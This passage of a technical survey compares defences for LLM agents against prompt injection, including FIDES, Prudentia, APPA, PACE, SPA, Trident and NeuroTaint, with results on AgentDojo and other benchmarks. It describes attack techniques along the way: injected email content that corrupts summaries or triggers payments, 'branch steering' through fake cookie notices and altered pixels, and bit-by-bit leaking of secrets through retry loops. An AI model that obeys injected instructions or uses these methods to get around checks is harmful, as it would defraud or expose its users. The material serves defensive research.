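An injection can also corrupt the content of a permitted message. If the user asks for a summary of three emails, an injection in one of them can make the isolated model write an empty summary. The agent will send it to the right person, and no policy on the choice of tool or recipient will block it.

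*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) aims for a stronger guarantee. It defines a small programming language for agents and proves that it satisfies a form of non-interference that allows for the randomness of models and ignores leaks through whether the program finishes. The paper argues that ignoring control flow gives the weakest protection where data and control are interchangeable, because control flow can then leak information efficiently. An agent fits that description well because its model turns text into a series of actions.

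### Task completion on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024, simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging app Slack. It has 97 ordinary user tasks and 36 attack goals. Costa and colleagues ran FIDES on it with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. The table shows the share of tasks completed with GPT-4o without an attack, averaged over five runs.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Mean of the four |
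| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No policy checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
| Conservative labels with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% |
| Tasks whose steps do not depend on tool results | 95.0% | 90.0% | 56.2% | 57.1% | 74.6% |

Conservative labels with checks halved task completion. FIDES recovered about eight percentage points of that loss on average, and its lead over conservative labels grew to 16 points with o1.

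The last row shows roughly what FIDES could achieve with a perfect model. FIDES was already close to that limit in banking. Many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids. In the workspace tasks, FIDES was 36 points short of the limit. The policy was not the main reason, since turning the checks off raised completion only from 59.0% to 63.5%. GPT-4o often mixed up variable names or failed to use the isolated model when it should have. Task completion is therefore only a rough guide to false alarms, because the model's own mistakes also lower it.

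Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the plain agent and 21 against FIDES. With checks, no attack succeeded against any agent, after Costa and colleagues read the runs and removed a few successes that AgentDojo's scoring had counted. In some of the removed cases the program had blocked the call, in others the policy allowed the action, and in others the injection changed only the wording of a text.

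In this test, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. Nobody setting up a real agent knows in advance which fields attacks will use. They report that the policies didn't check tool arguments, so an untrusted value could still reach a tool if the call came from a trusted conversation.

In one banking run, the user asked the agent to change the password if it found a suspicious transaction. The program hid the subject lines, which were untrusted, but showed the amounts, which counted as trusted. The model saw a large amount, judged it suspicious and changed the password. No rule stopped the change, even though anyone who sends the user money chooses the amount.

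### Endorsing data instead of approving calls

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, repeated the AgentDojo test with newer models and the same policies. Several of them had also worked on FIDES. They point out that earlier comparisons were unfair to labelled agents, because real products without labels usually make a person approve every consequential call. They therefore counted approvals too. These are their results with GPT-5:

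| Agent | Tasks completed with no approvals | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Approvals across all completed tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A person approves every consequential call | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Conservative labels | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

Prudentia is their own agent, built on FIDES. The program enforces the same rules as before, but the model can now see the label of its conversation and the policy of each tool, and it has to explain its plan before it opens a variable. It can then avoid opening untrusted text that it doesn't need, or wait to open it until no consequential calls remain.

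The model can also ask the user to endorse the contents of a variable. Suppose a harmless email contains a to-do list of ten tasks that each need a consequential call. If the model reads the email without an endorsement, the user has to approve all ten calls. Once the user endorses the email, the program treats it as trusted, and the agent can do all ten tasks without asking again.

That saves a lot of clicking but makes each decision more important. A user who endorses a list with nine real items and one injected item has authorised all ten. Approving the calls separately gives the user a chance to notice the injected one. The test doesn't measure this risk, because Kolluri and colleagues counted approvals in runs without attacks and assumed the user would say yes. They leave the design of the approval screen to future work, and acknowledge that people who see too many requests start to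 approve them without thinking. They did not let the agent ask for similar blanket permission to release secrets, because whether a release is appropriate depends too much on the situation.

Prudentia also depends on a capable model. With GPT-4o, it completed only 42.5% of tasks without approvals, compared with 50.3% for FIDES. By the paper's rough estimate for GPT-4o, Prudentia cost about four to ten times as much per task as conservative labels alone, though it had not been optimized for cost.

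Costa and colleagues mention an easier kind of endorsement, in which software relabels a document as trusted after a classifier finds no injection in it. They warn against relying on this too much. If an attacker got past the classifier, the software would treat their text as if the user had written it.

### Dropping labels that seem irrelevant

In the example with Dana, the email did not influence the request to send the report. A tracker that could detect this could leave the email's label off the request. Several methods are designed to identify which parts of the context influenced an answer and pass on only the labels of those parts.

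*Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to put fewer labels on a model's answer. As Costa and colleagues describe it, the method looks for a smaller set of messages that leads to a similar answer, runs the model again on that set alone, and gives the new answer only those messages' labels. Costa and colleagues call the new answers comparable in usefulness to the originals, but they left the method out of FIDES for simplicity, so their AgentDojo figures don't measure its effect.

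Running the model again is an important safeguard. If the method wrongly drops the supplier's email, the new answer will lack something the user wanted, but it cannot contain anything from the email, because the model did not see the email on the second run. An error in the estimate is therefore more likely to harm the answer's quality than to make its label wrong. However, the choice of which messages to keep still depends on the full context, including the email. An outsider might be able to influence that choice, and the label would not show it. This is a flow through a branch, which explicit secrecy does not cover anyway.

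RTBAS, by Zhong and colleagues (2025), screens the context in two ways. One looks at the model's attention, the internal weights that show which parts of the input it drew on, and the other has a language model judge which parts mattered. If the screening can't establish that a call is safe, RTBAS asks the user to confirm it (Li, Wang and colleagues, *PACE*, 2026).

The request for confirmation helps when the screening has low confidence, but not when it is wrong with high confidence. Any tracker that drops a label because of such a judgement replaces a guarantee with an estimate, unless it also removes the text and runs the model again. The model making the judgement also reads text that an attacker may have written to mislead it.

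*GIF* (2026) proposes a numeric label instead of a yes-or-no one. It slightly changes the internal representation of each part of the input and measures how far the distribution of possible outputs shifts. A policy can then ignore flows below some threshold. Choosing the threshold is difficult, because a few words can determine whether an agent pays an invoice. A measure based on small changes could also underrate a direct instruction that the model would still obey after a slight rewording.

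### Reading untrusted text in a separate branch

*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) keeps the conservative rule but moves the reading elsewhere. It starts from a proof that a conversation's label can only tighten, whatever the agent reads. With 50 possible readers and two levels of trust, the label can tighten at most 51 times.

Their system lets the agent open a temporary copy of the conversation, called a child branch:

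1. The agent fixes the form of the answer in advance. For a bug report on a public website, this could be a ticket number, a severity from a short list and a component from another list.
2. The program copies the conversation into the child branch, along with its label. Without the label, an agent could launder secrets by carrying them into a fresh branch.
3. The child branch reads the website and becomes untrusted. The parent conversation keeps its label.
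4. The program checks that the answer has the agreed form, passes it to the parent and deletes the child's conversation.

The form may include true-or-false values, numbers within limits and items from closed lists, but no free text. An answer that passes the check on the form can still be false. For example, a malicious website can get the child branch to report a critical bug as minor. According to Kravchenko and colleagues, the answer stays untrusted unless whoever deploys the system decides to treat it as trusted. The branch is certain to remove the injected instructions, but it can't undo anything the child did in the outside world, such as sending a message.

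APPA checks both the label a conversation has before a call and the label it would have afterwards. The second check is needed for tools that read and send in one step. For example, a tool that emails a confidential ledger would pass the first check if the agent had not yet read anything secret. When APPA refuses a call, it lists the permitted ways to proceed, such as getting approval for that exact call. This approval is narrower than an endorsement because it applies only to that call and leaves the labels unchanged.

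Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. They used AgentThreatBench, an existing set of 24 tasks, and Bench-Corp, a set of 20 longer office tasks. No attack succeeded in 1,320 runs with APPA. The Wilson interval for the attack success rate has an upper limit of 0.3% if every run is treated as independent. But the runs repeat the same 44 tasks, and with only 44 independent cases the upper limit would be 8%.

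APPA completed 64% to 77% of the runs on AgentThreatBench and 87% to 91% on Bench-Corp. The best evidence for branches comes from Bench-Corp with GPT-5.6 Luna, where completion fell from 88% to 56.5% without them. Without the suggestions after a refusal, it fell to 35%. No attack succeeded in either case, so these features reduced false alarms without adding any misses that the test could detect.

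The comparison with FIDES is much weaker evidence, because Kravchenko and colleagues wrote the FIDES policies themselves, and those policies didn't include some of the rules that Bench-Corp tests, such as sending something exactly once. Two FIDES set-ups completed only 36% to 46% of Bench-Corp runs, and attacks succeeded in 26% to 35%.

On AgentThreatBench's memory tasks, with ordinary prompts, the simpler FIDES set-up completed all 150 runs across the three models, while APPA completed only 71. That FIDES set-up did not check what went from the agent's memory to the user. The same missing check let through 103 of 150 attacks when the prompt encouraged the model to follow instructions it found in data.

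### Checking each call against the user's request

PACE, from October 2026, uses a second kind of evidence. Li and colleagues argue that labels get lost in agents because data repeatedly passes through components that no tracker can inspect. Their program therefore records the data paths that tools declare and makes two checks just before each call.

The path check compares every argument with values the program has already handled, to trace the argument's origin. It also detects secrets in common encodings, such as base64. If a declared path leads from untrusted or secret data to an unsafe effect, the check tries to cut the path, nearly always by blocking the call. The authority check turns the user's request into a list of permissions, with limits on things like resources, arguments and spending, and tests whether they cover everything the call would do. It does not consider where the data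 came from, and text written by the model cannot add to the list.

Li and colleagues ran PACE and a taint tracker on AgentDojo with three models. The tracker carried labels through hashes and saved sessions. The first figure in each cell is the share of user tasks completed, and the second is the success rate of the most effective type of attack.

| Defence | Qwen 3.8-27B | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna |
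| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 62.6% / 48.0% | 75.7% / 99.8% | 73.8% / 100% |
| Taint tracker | 29.8% / 1.0% | 54.0% / 33.3% | 56.0% / 55.0% |
| PACE | 59.7% / 0% | 75.3% / 5.1% | 72.1% / 8.1% |

The taint tracker blocked many legitimate tasks and still missed more than half of the strongest attacks on GPT-5.6 Luna. With conservative labels and strict checks on consequential calls, we would expect almost no attacks to succeed, as in the FIDES test. This tracker presumably lost labels when the model rewrote text, but Li and colleagues don't break down the causes.

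They also tested the two checks separately with Qwen, on a smaller set of AgentDojo cases. Without any defence, the agent completed 76.8% of tasks and 37.4% of attacks succeeded. Each check stopped every attack on its own, but task completion fell to 13.6% with the path check alone and 64.6% with the authority check alone. It was 67.2% with the full system. Most of the path check's alarms were for calls the user had asked for, and a program can't learn from labels, however precise, whether the user asked for a call.

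Li and colleagues prove that the certified version of PACE keeps every declared path cut, but the version that produced these results lacks that full guarantee. It can restore a call that the path check blocked if the authority check approves it, which reopens the path. Even the certified version covers only declared paths. The path check misses paraphrases, translations and short fragments of a secret, as well as hidden reads inside a tool. PACE doesn't replace its guarantee with a model's estimate, which RTBAS can do, but the guarantee depends on complete tool descriptions and a correct reading of the user's request.

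Task completion fell by at most three percentage points across the full benchmarks, but it fell from 66.7% to 33.3% in the smaller sample from AgentDyn, another set of agent tasks.

The attack rates also conflict with other published results. Kravchenko and colleagues left AgentDojo out of their tests because current models resisted all its injections without any defence, but Li and colleagues found that attacks almost always succeeded against two of the same models. Results for FIDES also differ on WASP, a benchmark for agents that use a web browser. Kolluri and colleagues report that FIDES does about as well there as Prudentia, which stopped every attack and completed 50% to 85% of tasks. In Li and colleagues' version of FIDES, which used other models, up to 40% of attacks succeeded and task completion ranged from zero to 60%. Differences this large make it risky to compare two defences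 unless the same team tested both in the same way, and even then the team may know its own system better.

Li and colleagues also ran a search that repeatedly rewrote its injections in response to what the agent did. It succeeded on 21 of 30 goals against the undefended agent and on none against PACE, where the interval for the success rate was 0% to 11.4%. All 30 goals lay outside what the user had authorised, and none came from the banking tasks, where a user is most likely to authorise something open-ended, such as paying the bill in a file. The permission then has to allow whatever amount and account the file gives, so whoever wrote the file can choose both.

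## Limiting what untrusted data can decide in an agent's plan

In the bill example, the user lets a file determine how much to pay and to whom. Most requests leave less to outside data, and for many, a model can write the whole plan, including branches and loops, before it reads any of that data. The orchestration code then carries out the plan as written. An email can't add a step to a finished plan, but it may still determine which of the planned steps run.

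### What a fixed plan protects

The email program is a plan of this kind. An outsider's email cannot make the program use a third address or delete a file, but it still influences which of the two addresses the program uses.

Several papers compare their work with CaMeL, a 2025 system that plans in this way. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes its design. One model turns the user's request into code but has no access to the values the code produces, while an isolated model interprets outside text but cannot change the code. Each value has a record of where it came from and who may read it, and each tool's policy checks those records. Without the policies, CaMeL still keeps the two models apart but does not check data flow, according to *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026).

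*The LLMbda Calculus* reports that CaMeL misses hidden implicit flows even with policies, because it updates a variable's label only on the branch that the program takes. The earlier program with the `quiet` flag contains such a flow.

### Branch steering

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested fixed plans on agents that operate a computer through its screen. Such an agent normally looks at a screenshot before each click. A fixed plan has to anticipate what the screen might show, so it asks an isolated vision model questions such as whether a cookie notice is visible, and branches on the answers. This makes for much longer plans than in AgentDojo, where tools have names and defined arguments:

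| Average per plan | AgentDojo | Computer use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 39.7 |
| Branches that depend on a model's output | 1.9 | 24.2 |

A false answer at any of those 24 branches can change what the program does next. Foerster and colleagues use the term "branch steering" for attacks that alter the vision model's input so that the program takes a path that is in the plan but serves the attacker. In one test, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice and led the agent to another website. In another, altered pixels in an advertisement made the model pick the wrong link and give a plausible reason for it.

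An attacker can redirect an agent or make its task fail with only one false answer. Foerster and colleagues consider a fraudulent payment much harder, because the user's task must already include a payment and the attacker has to control at least two answers, such as the location of the recipient field and of the confirm button. That difficulty gives some protection to agents that click through web pages, but less to orchestration code with a payment tool, where a plan can contain a line like `if approved: pay(invoice)` and one false answer is enough to trigger the payment.

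The two defences tested both stop the run if something looks wrong. One compares the vision model's answer with the page's underlying structure. The other uses a second model to check the answer against the screenshot.

| Defence | Attacks flagged | False alarms on harmless tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Check against page structure | 6 of 10 (interval 31% to 83%) | 4 of 17 (10% to 47%) |
| Added check by a second model | 5 of 10 (24% to 76%) | 3 of 17 (6% to 41%) |

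The two defences faced different versions of the fake notice, so the table can't show which is better. Nearly all the false alarms were genuine cookie notices. The altered pixels got past both defences, even with settings that strongly favoured security over usefulness. Narrower questions look more promising. Some attacks failed because the plan asked only for buttons, which a simple image advertisement could not imitate.

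Foerster and colleagues left out the data-flow policies of CaMeL and FIDES because a click at some coordinates has no fixed meaning that a policy could refer to. Their results therefore show what a fixed plan does without labels.

The fixed plan also reduced task completion. An agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 109 tasks when it looked at the screen before each step. With a fixed plan, it completed 31 of those at the first attempt and 62 in at least one of five attempts. The paper's headline figure of 57% is based on the 62 tasks, so it depends on having a way to pick out the successful attempt.

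### The program-counter label in SPA

SPA also fixes the plan in advance, but it labels the choices as well as the data. Its plans use a small language with six kinds of step: retrieve a stored result, call a tool, ask an isolated model, show something to the user, branch, and loop. Before any tool runs, a checker goes through the plan and works out a label for every value. It also keeps a program-counter label, pc. A step that uses the values x₁ to xₙ gets the label:

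> ℓ(step) = pc ⊔ ℓ(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(xₙ)

Inside a branch that tests p, or a loop over a collection v, the program-counter label becomes:

> pc′ = pc ⊔ ℓ(p) for a branch, and pc′ = pc ⊔ ℓ(v) for a loop

If any tool call has a label that the tool's policy forbids, SPA rejects the whole plan.

The checker examines both sides of every branch because it doesn't know which one will run. This removes the difficulty that dynamic trackers have with skipped branches. SPA's language also forbids a plan from setting a variable inside a branch and using it afterwards. The email program therefore can't set a default recipient and overwrite it, and each side of the branch needs its own `send`. In Python-like form, the plan would be:

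```python
for email in inbox:                          # pc becomes untrusted
    urgent = ask_isolated_model(email.body)  # untrusted
    if urgent:                               # pc stays untrusted
        send(to=ON_CALL, text=email.subject)
    else:
        send(to=ARCHIVE, text=email.subject)
```

Both calls to `send` are untrusted, even though the addresses are constants. If `send` requires trusted input, SPA rejects the plan before any email is read. By contrast, the dynamic rules discussed for ordinary programs all let a message through when the model answers no.

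However, SPA would also reject harmless versions of this program. The loop alone makes every `send` untrusted, since outsiders determine how many emails there are, so even a plan that forwarded every subject line to the archive, with no branch, would fail. SPA also sets one trust requirement for a whole tool rather than one for each argument, so the untrusted subject line would be enough to block the call. SPA can't express the policy used so far, which allows an untrusted subject but not an untrusted recipient. Whoever deploys it would have to let `send` accept any untrusted input, including an untrusted recipient.

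### What SPA costs in completed tasks

Girrens and Wang ran SPA with the model GPT-5.4 nano on AgentDojo's 97 tasks and in 949 runs with attacks. They also made AgentDojo-MQ, a version that splits each task into two to five requests so that later requests depend on stored results. SPA keeps each stored result's label and shows the planning model only a description of the result. If a user saves a malicious invoice on Monday and asks the agent to pay it on Tuesday, the account number is still labeled untrusted.

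| Benchmark | Tasks completed without label checks | Tasks completed with label checks | Attack success without checks | Attack success with checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDojo | 53.0% | 29.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo-MQ | 62.5% | 35.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The completion rates give more weight to groups of tasks with more attack runs. If every AgentDojo task is counted equally, the number completed falls from 51 to 27. The checker rejected the plan in about 53% of AgentDojo runs. The remaining 0.2% of attacks on AgentDojo-MQ includes two runs that the benchmark scored as successful even though SPA had rejected the plan.

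Most rejections happened because a plan passed untrusted tool output directly to a tool that required trusted input. That is an explicit flow, so these figures don't measure the effect of tracking branches. Girrens and Wang classed only 9 of the 97 tasks as having a condition that determines a later action. They did not test SPA with only the program-counter label turned off, so the label's separate effect is unknown.

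The benefit of the labels is just as hard to judge, because the fixed plan alone stopped all but four of the 949 attacks, and those four all occurred in the same banking task. AgentDojo's attacks mostly try to insert new instructions, which a fixed plan ignores. They do little to test whether a false answer can send a plan down the wrong branch, which is the problem the program-counter label addresses.

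### How many bits an outsider controls

Another approach lets untrusted data influence the plan but limits how much. An answer with k possible values can carry at most log₂ k bits.

| What the program learns | Possible results | Capacity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One yes-or-no answer | 2 | 1 bit |
| A choice from eight categories | 8 | 3 bits |
| Yes-or-no answers for 40 emails | 2⁴⁰ | 40 bits |
| The same 40-email loop, run on 30 days | 2¹²⁰⁰ | 1,200 bits |

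These are upper limits, which are the right figures for security because an attacker can phrase emails to get whichever answers they want. If the emails were ordinary and a tenth of them were urgent, each answer would carry about 0.47 bits on average, or 19 bits for 40 emails.

The limit also depends on how the program queries the isolated model. If it sends each email in a separate call, an outsider who wrote three of the 40 emails controls at most three bits. If it puts all 40 in one prompt, a single malicious email could influence all 40 answers.

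The same calculation applies to secrets. A program that takes one visible yes-or-no action per run, based on a 128-bit key, could reveal the key in 128 runs. With 40 such actions per run, it would need only four runs. *The LLMbda Calculus* describes such a leak in CaMeL, whose policy checks run inside an ordinary Python loop that retries after a failure. Whether a check blocks a run can depend on a secret, and the result then reveals one bit of it. Leaking one bit would be tolerable, but the loop carries no labels and can repeat the test until it has revealed the whole secret.

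When Foerster and colleagues adapted FIDES to computer use, they let the planning model read yes-or-no answers about the screen, and realised that it could learn everything on the screen by asking enough questions. They therefore capped each run at 70 calls and each stored variable at five uses. If every call returned only one bit, a run could still reveal 70 bits.

*Trident* (2026) presents an agent that enforces a limit in bits. Its planning model sees only answers with a fixed set of possible values, and the program charges each one to an influence budget, β. An attacker can also send signals by making a query fail or provoking a refusal, so the program charges those to a feedback budget, σ. With the user's input and the model's randomness held fixed, the number of observable courses of action, N, that an attacker can choose between is:

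> N ≤ 2^(β + σ)

The paper includes a computer-checked proof of this limit. With five bits of influence and no feedback, a plan could contain one question with eight possible answers and two yes-or-no questions. That gives at most 32 courses of action, few enough for a person to check one by one. The email loop's 40 bits would allow far too many to check this way. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests recording in each label how much information an output carries about each source.

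Capacity doesn't measure harm, though. If the possible results would cause losses L₁ to Lₖ, the worst case is:

> worst loss = max(L₁, …, Lₖ)

A limit on bits needs to be combined with limits on actions, because one bit can determine whether an agent pays a fraudulent $50,000 invoice, while three bits might only determine which of eight folders an email goes into. In an example from *Trident*, an email from a caterer asks for payment, and the policy allows one payment of up to $5,000 to one of three vendors on file. A forged request can determine which vendor is paid, which is about 1.6 bits, but the company can lose at most $5,000. Without the limit of one payment, several small payments could add up to a large one.

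### Whether agents should enforce non-interference

Costa and colleagues settled for explicit secrecy because full non-interference would block nearly every public action once the model had read a secret. They note that TaintDroid and web browsers make the same compromise. The *Trident* paper explains why non-interference is harder on agents than on ordinary programs. In a program, the label of a branch's condition stops applying when the branch ends, but an agent that decides again after every result never leaves the branch, so its labels only build up.

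SPA addresses this by calling the planning model once instead of repeatedly, so every branch has a definite end. In the earlier example, conservative labels did not allow the agent to both put a supplier's delivery date in the calendar and send Dana a report. In SPA, the step that sends the report would be allowed because it lies outside any branch and uses nothing from the email. The argument about the agent loop therefore doesn't apply to fixed plans.

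Dana might still not get the report. If the calendar tool requires trusted input, the supplier's date fails the check and SPA rejects the entire plan. It doesn't let the planning model try again, because an agent could then keep revising an unsafe plan until the checker accepted it. The user would have to make two separate requests.

Girrens and Wang acknowledge that many legitimate jobs require an agent to act on outside data, and they say that strong integrity enforcement inherently makes agents less useful. They suggest labeling individual fields, setting separate requirements for each argument, and endorsing data only after an explicit check. SPA's rule also leaves one way for untrusted data to affect a run, because the program stops if a tool fails or returns badly formed data. An outsider may therefore be able to prevent later steps.

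*The LLMbda Calculus* objects to FIDES mainly because its exceptions are hard to audit. When a policy accepts an untrusted yes or no, a reviewer looking at the run can't tell an intended exception from a leak. The calculus instead requires an explicit endorsement in the code, and the paper proves that endorsing untrusted data does not weaken the protection of secrets. Costa and colleagues did not use the FIDES exception in their own tests, so their AgentDojo results don't measure its risk.

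An agent written in the calculus completed about as many AgentDojo banking tasks as CaMeL did without its policy checks. Turning those checks on halves CaMeL's completion rate. Attacks on the new agent succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. This is good evidence that an agent can enforce non-interference and still be useful, though it comes from only one of AgentDojo's four settings. The proof also doesn't specify which labels a payment tool should refuse, and both usefulness and security depend heavily on that choice.

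### Which approach suits which task

A fixed plan without branches is enough when the request names every action, such as telling Jane that the user will be 15 minutes late. Explicit tracking, as in FIDES, works well when outside text only supplies content, as when an agent summarises emails and sends the summary to a known person. Costa and colleagues classify most AgentDojo tasks as having steps that don't depend on what the tools return, although many banking and Slack tasks are exceptions.

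SPA suits work where a wrong choice would do serious harm and most of the data is trusted. An agent that pays staff according to an internal database can branch and loop freely, because the data doesn't lower the program-counter label. SPA would block the same agent from acting on invoices from strangers, which is reasonable if a person can take over. SPA would make little sense for a mailbox assistant whose main job is to respond to strangers.

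An agent can't fully plan some tasks in advance, such as dealing with whatever a caterer's email asks for. A budget like Trident's suits these tasks better, if individual actions have limits too. On a new benchmark of 45 such tasks, Trident completed 54% to 74% under attack, depending on the model. On average, it completed more than CaMeL, FIDES or another defence called Progent, although the team that built Trident also designed the benchmark. No tested attack succeeded when a person reviewed the calls that Trident referred for approval.

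A request like "Do what Jane's email says" lets the email decide what the agent does. The *Trident* paper concludes that no policy can always tell the user's intention from an attacker's in such a case. The agent can still refuse dangerous tool calls, but someone has to check with Jane before it sends any money.

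## Comparing misses and false alarms in agent runs

Most of the agent tests described so far counted successful attacks and completed tasks. Neither count measures a tracker's error rate, since an attack can also fail because the model ignored it. To count misses and false alarms, a test must establish whether untrusted data influenced a sink. Cai and colleagues tried to do this with TaintBench, a benchmark from April 2026, and used it to compare their own tool, NeuroTaint, with a baseline based on FIDES. NeuroTaint made far fewer errors of both kinds, but the baseline seems to be a poor approximation of FIDES.

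### How TaintBench labels a flow

TaintBench has 400 scenarios, 20 for each of 20 open-source agent frameworks, such as AutoGen and LangGraph. Half of the scenarios contain a flow. In one of these, the agent follows an instruction on a web page to include a reworded version of a confidential patient note in its report. In another, the agent saves a confidential forecast to its memory and uses it in a report three days later.

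The other 200 scenarios contain no flow, though many look as if they might:

- In 140, the agent uses both a source and a sink, but the source doesn't affect the sink.
- Forty are clean runs.
- In 14, the agent writes about the same topic as the untrusted text without drawing on it.
- In six, the model could have written the output from general knowledge.

The labels come from the scenario templates, in which Cai and colleagues specified whether the source should affect the sink. They then adapted the templates to each framework's tools. Two of the researchers reviewed all 400 scenarios and a sample of runs. Where they disagreed, they considered whether the sink call should have needed the source's content. They fixed the labels before comparing the tools.

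However, a label describes what should happen, and an agent may do something else. If the agent ignores a malicious web page, the scenario is still labeled as containing a flow, so when a tool correctly reports nothing, that counts as a miss. To limit the effect of chance, Cai and colleagues ran each scenario five times and counted a report only if the tool made it in at least three runs. The agents used GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly weak model.

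### How NeuroTaint looks for a flow

NeuroTaint records a run as it happens and judges it afterwards. For each sink call, it works out which sources the agent had read, including any that came through memory from an earlier session. It then looks for evidence in this order:

1. **Planted markers.** NeuroTaint adds a unique random string to everything a source returns. If the string turns up in the arguments of a sink call, the agent almost certainly copied it from the source.
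2. **Text overlap.** NeuroTaint finds the longest sequence that the source and the argument have in common, and divides its length by the length of the shorter text. It reports a flow if the result is at least 0.15.
3. **Similar meaning.** A small model turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. NeuroTaint reports a flow if the similarity is at least 0.60, or 0.85 for text retrieved from memory.
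4. **Similar meaning in one part.** A malicious sentence can get lost in a long web page, so NeuroTaint also splits the source into short pieces and compares each piece with the argument.
5. **Asking a model.** If the text gives no evidence, NeuroTaint replaces the source's content with something neutral, such as "No relevant information found." It then asks a model whether the agent would still have made the same call. If the answer is no, it reports a flow.

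For vectors a and b, the similarity in the third stage is the cosine of the angle between them:

> similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The last stage is meant for cases where a source influences the agent's choice without leaving any text in the call. The model reads two versions of the history and predicts what the agent would have done.

NeuroTaint also removes only one source at a time. If two emails contain the same instruction, the agent would probably make the same call if either one were removed, so the model could answer both questions correctly and NeuroTaint would still miss the flow. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem in a related method, which removes one input and checks how much less likely the output becomes. The method ranked an input the model had used higher than an irrelevant one 93% to 97% of the time, depending on the model. When the prompt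 contained two more copies of the same content, this fell to between 54% and 69%, while guessing would give 50%.

### Where the errors fell

These are the results on TaintBench:

| | NeuroTaint | FIDES baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real flows reported | 187 | 108 |
| Real flows missed | 13 | 92 |
| False alarms | 16 | 106 |
| Scenarios correctly left alone | 184 | 94 |
| Recall | 93.5% | 54.0% |
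| Precision | 92.1% | 50.5% |

The baseline flagged 54% of the scenarios with a flow and 53% of those without one, so an alert gave almost no information about whether a flow existed.

Cai and colleagues also sorted the 200 flows by the main evidence needed to detect them:

| Evidence needed | Flows | Found by NeuroTaint | Found by baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planted marker | 15 | 15 (100%) | 9 (60%) |
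| Text overlap | 45 | 45 (100%) | 36 (80%) |
| Similar meaning | 85 | 75 (88%) | 40 (47%) |
| Similar meaning in one part | 15 | 15 (100%) | 6 (40%) |
| Whether the call depended on the source | 40 | 37 (93%) | 17 (43%) |

Ten of NeuroTaint's 13 misses are in the "similar meaning" row. In seven of these, the agent had reworded the text several times, until too little of the original meaning was left to pass the threshold.

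Rewording explains little of the gap between the tools, though. Of the 42 flows with repeated rewording, NeuroTaint found 35 and the baseline found 31. The gap is much wider for flows that crossed between sessions or agents, where NeuroTaint found 28 of 30 and the baseline found five. Saving labels along with stored data, as recommended earlier for databases and queues, would presumably close much of that gap without analyzing meaning.

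NeuroTaint's false alarms are even more concentrated. It raised a false alarm in all 14 scenarios where the output merely shared a topic with the untrusted text, but in only one of the 140 where an unrelated source and sink occurred together. Its overall false-alarm rate of 8% therefore depends heavily on the benchmark's mix of scenarios. An agent that reads news about a company and then writes about that company from the user's own notes could trigger a false alarm nearly every time.

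Two features of the test may have helped NeuroTaint. Its makers also built the benchmark, whose groups of flows match the tool's stages. They also write that "safe-control policies" used a similarity threshold of 0.95 instead of 0.60. If those policies cover the scenarios without a flow, NeuroTaint used a stricter threshold where any alert would have been a false alarm. Nobody could set the threshold this way in real use, because it requires knowing in advance whether a flow exists.

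### Whether the baseline represents FIDES

The baseline reported nothing on four of the 20 frameworks (Google ADK, AgentScope, browser-use and Skyvern), which account for 40 of its 92 misses. Excluding them raises its recall to 108 of 160 (67.5%) and its false-alarm rate to 106 of 160 (66%), so its alerts are still nearly uninformative.

The absence of alerts in all eighty scenarios looks more like a fault in the setup than a weakness of the method. Three of the four frameworks use browser tools as sources, and none of the other 16 do. The rest of the results are also oddly regular, with the baseline raising exactly eight false alarms in ten on 12 frameworks and none on AutoGen or LangGraph. This suggests that its results depended a good deal on how it was connected to each framework.

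The bigger problem is that the baseline looked for known paths from source tools to sink tools, while the real FIDES uses conservative labels and should rarely miss a flow within one session. The baseline's 92 misses are therefore evidence about the path rule, not a miss rate for conservative labels.

Some of its false alarms are also intended behaviour, because the real FIDES blocks consequential calls from an untrusted conversation whether or not the untrusted text caused them. These blocks still matter to someone choosing a defence, but they are a drawback of the policy rather than an error in the tracking.

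FIDES can block a call before it happens, with a guarantee that holds if its labels and policies are right. NeuroTaint audits the log afterwards, when the email has already gone out. It gives no guarantee because it relies on thresholds and a model's output, and Cai and colleagues leave out attacks that use images or lookalike characters. It does show which source probably led to which action, and takes about a quarter of a second per run.

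Cai and colleagues also tried using a second model to check whether the action behind each of NeuroTaint's 203 alerts was unsafe enough to block. Using Claude Opus 4.6 as the reviewer removed all 16 false alarms but also eight real flows, raising the number of misses from 13 to 21. GPT-4.1 mini also removed all the false alarms, but the misses rose to 74.

### Why recall falls with stronger models

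Cai and colleagues repeated the test with more capable models running the agents:

| Model running the agent | NeuroTaint recall | NeuroTaint precision | Baseline recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 93.5% | 92.1% | 54.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.5% | 92.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.1% | 88.4% | 27.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.7% | 88.9% | 29.5% |

Stronger models more often refuse a suspicious instruction, so the untrusted text never reaches the sink, but the fixed labels still count those scenarios as flows. Recall in this table therefore depends on both how often the agent followed such instructions and how often NeuroTaint detected the resulting flows. NeuroTaint probably didn't become much worse at finding flows.

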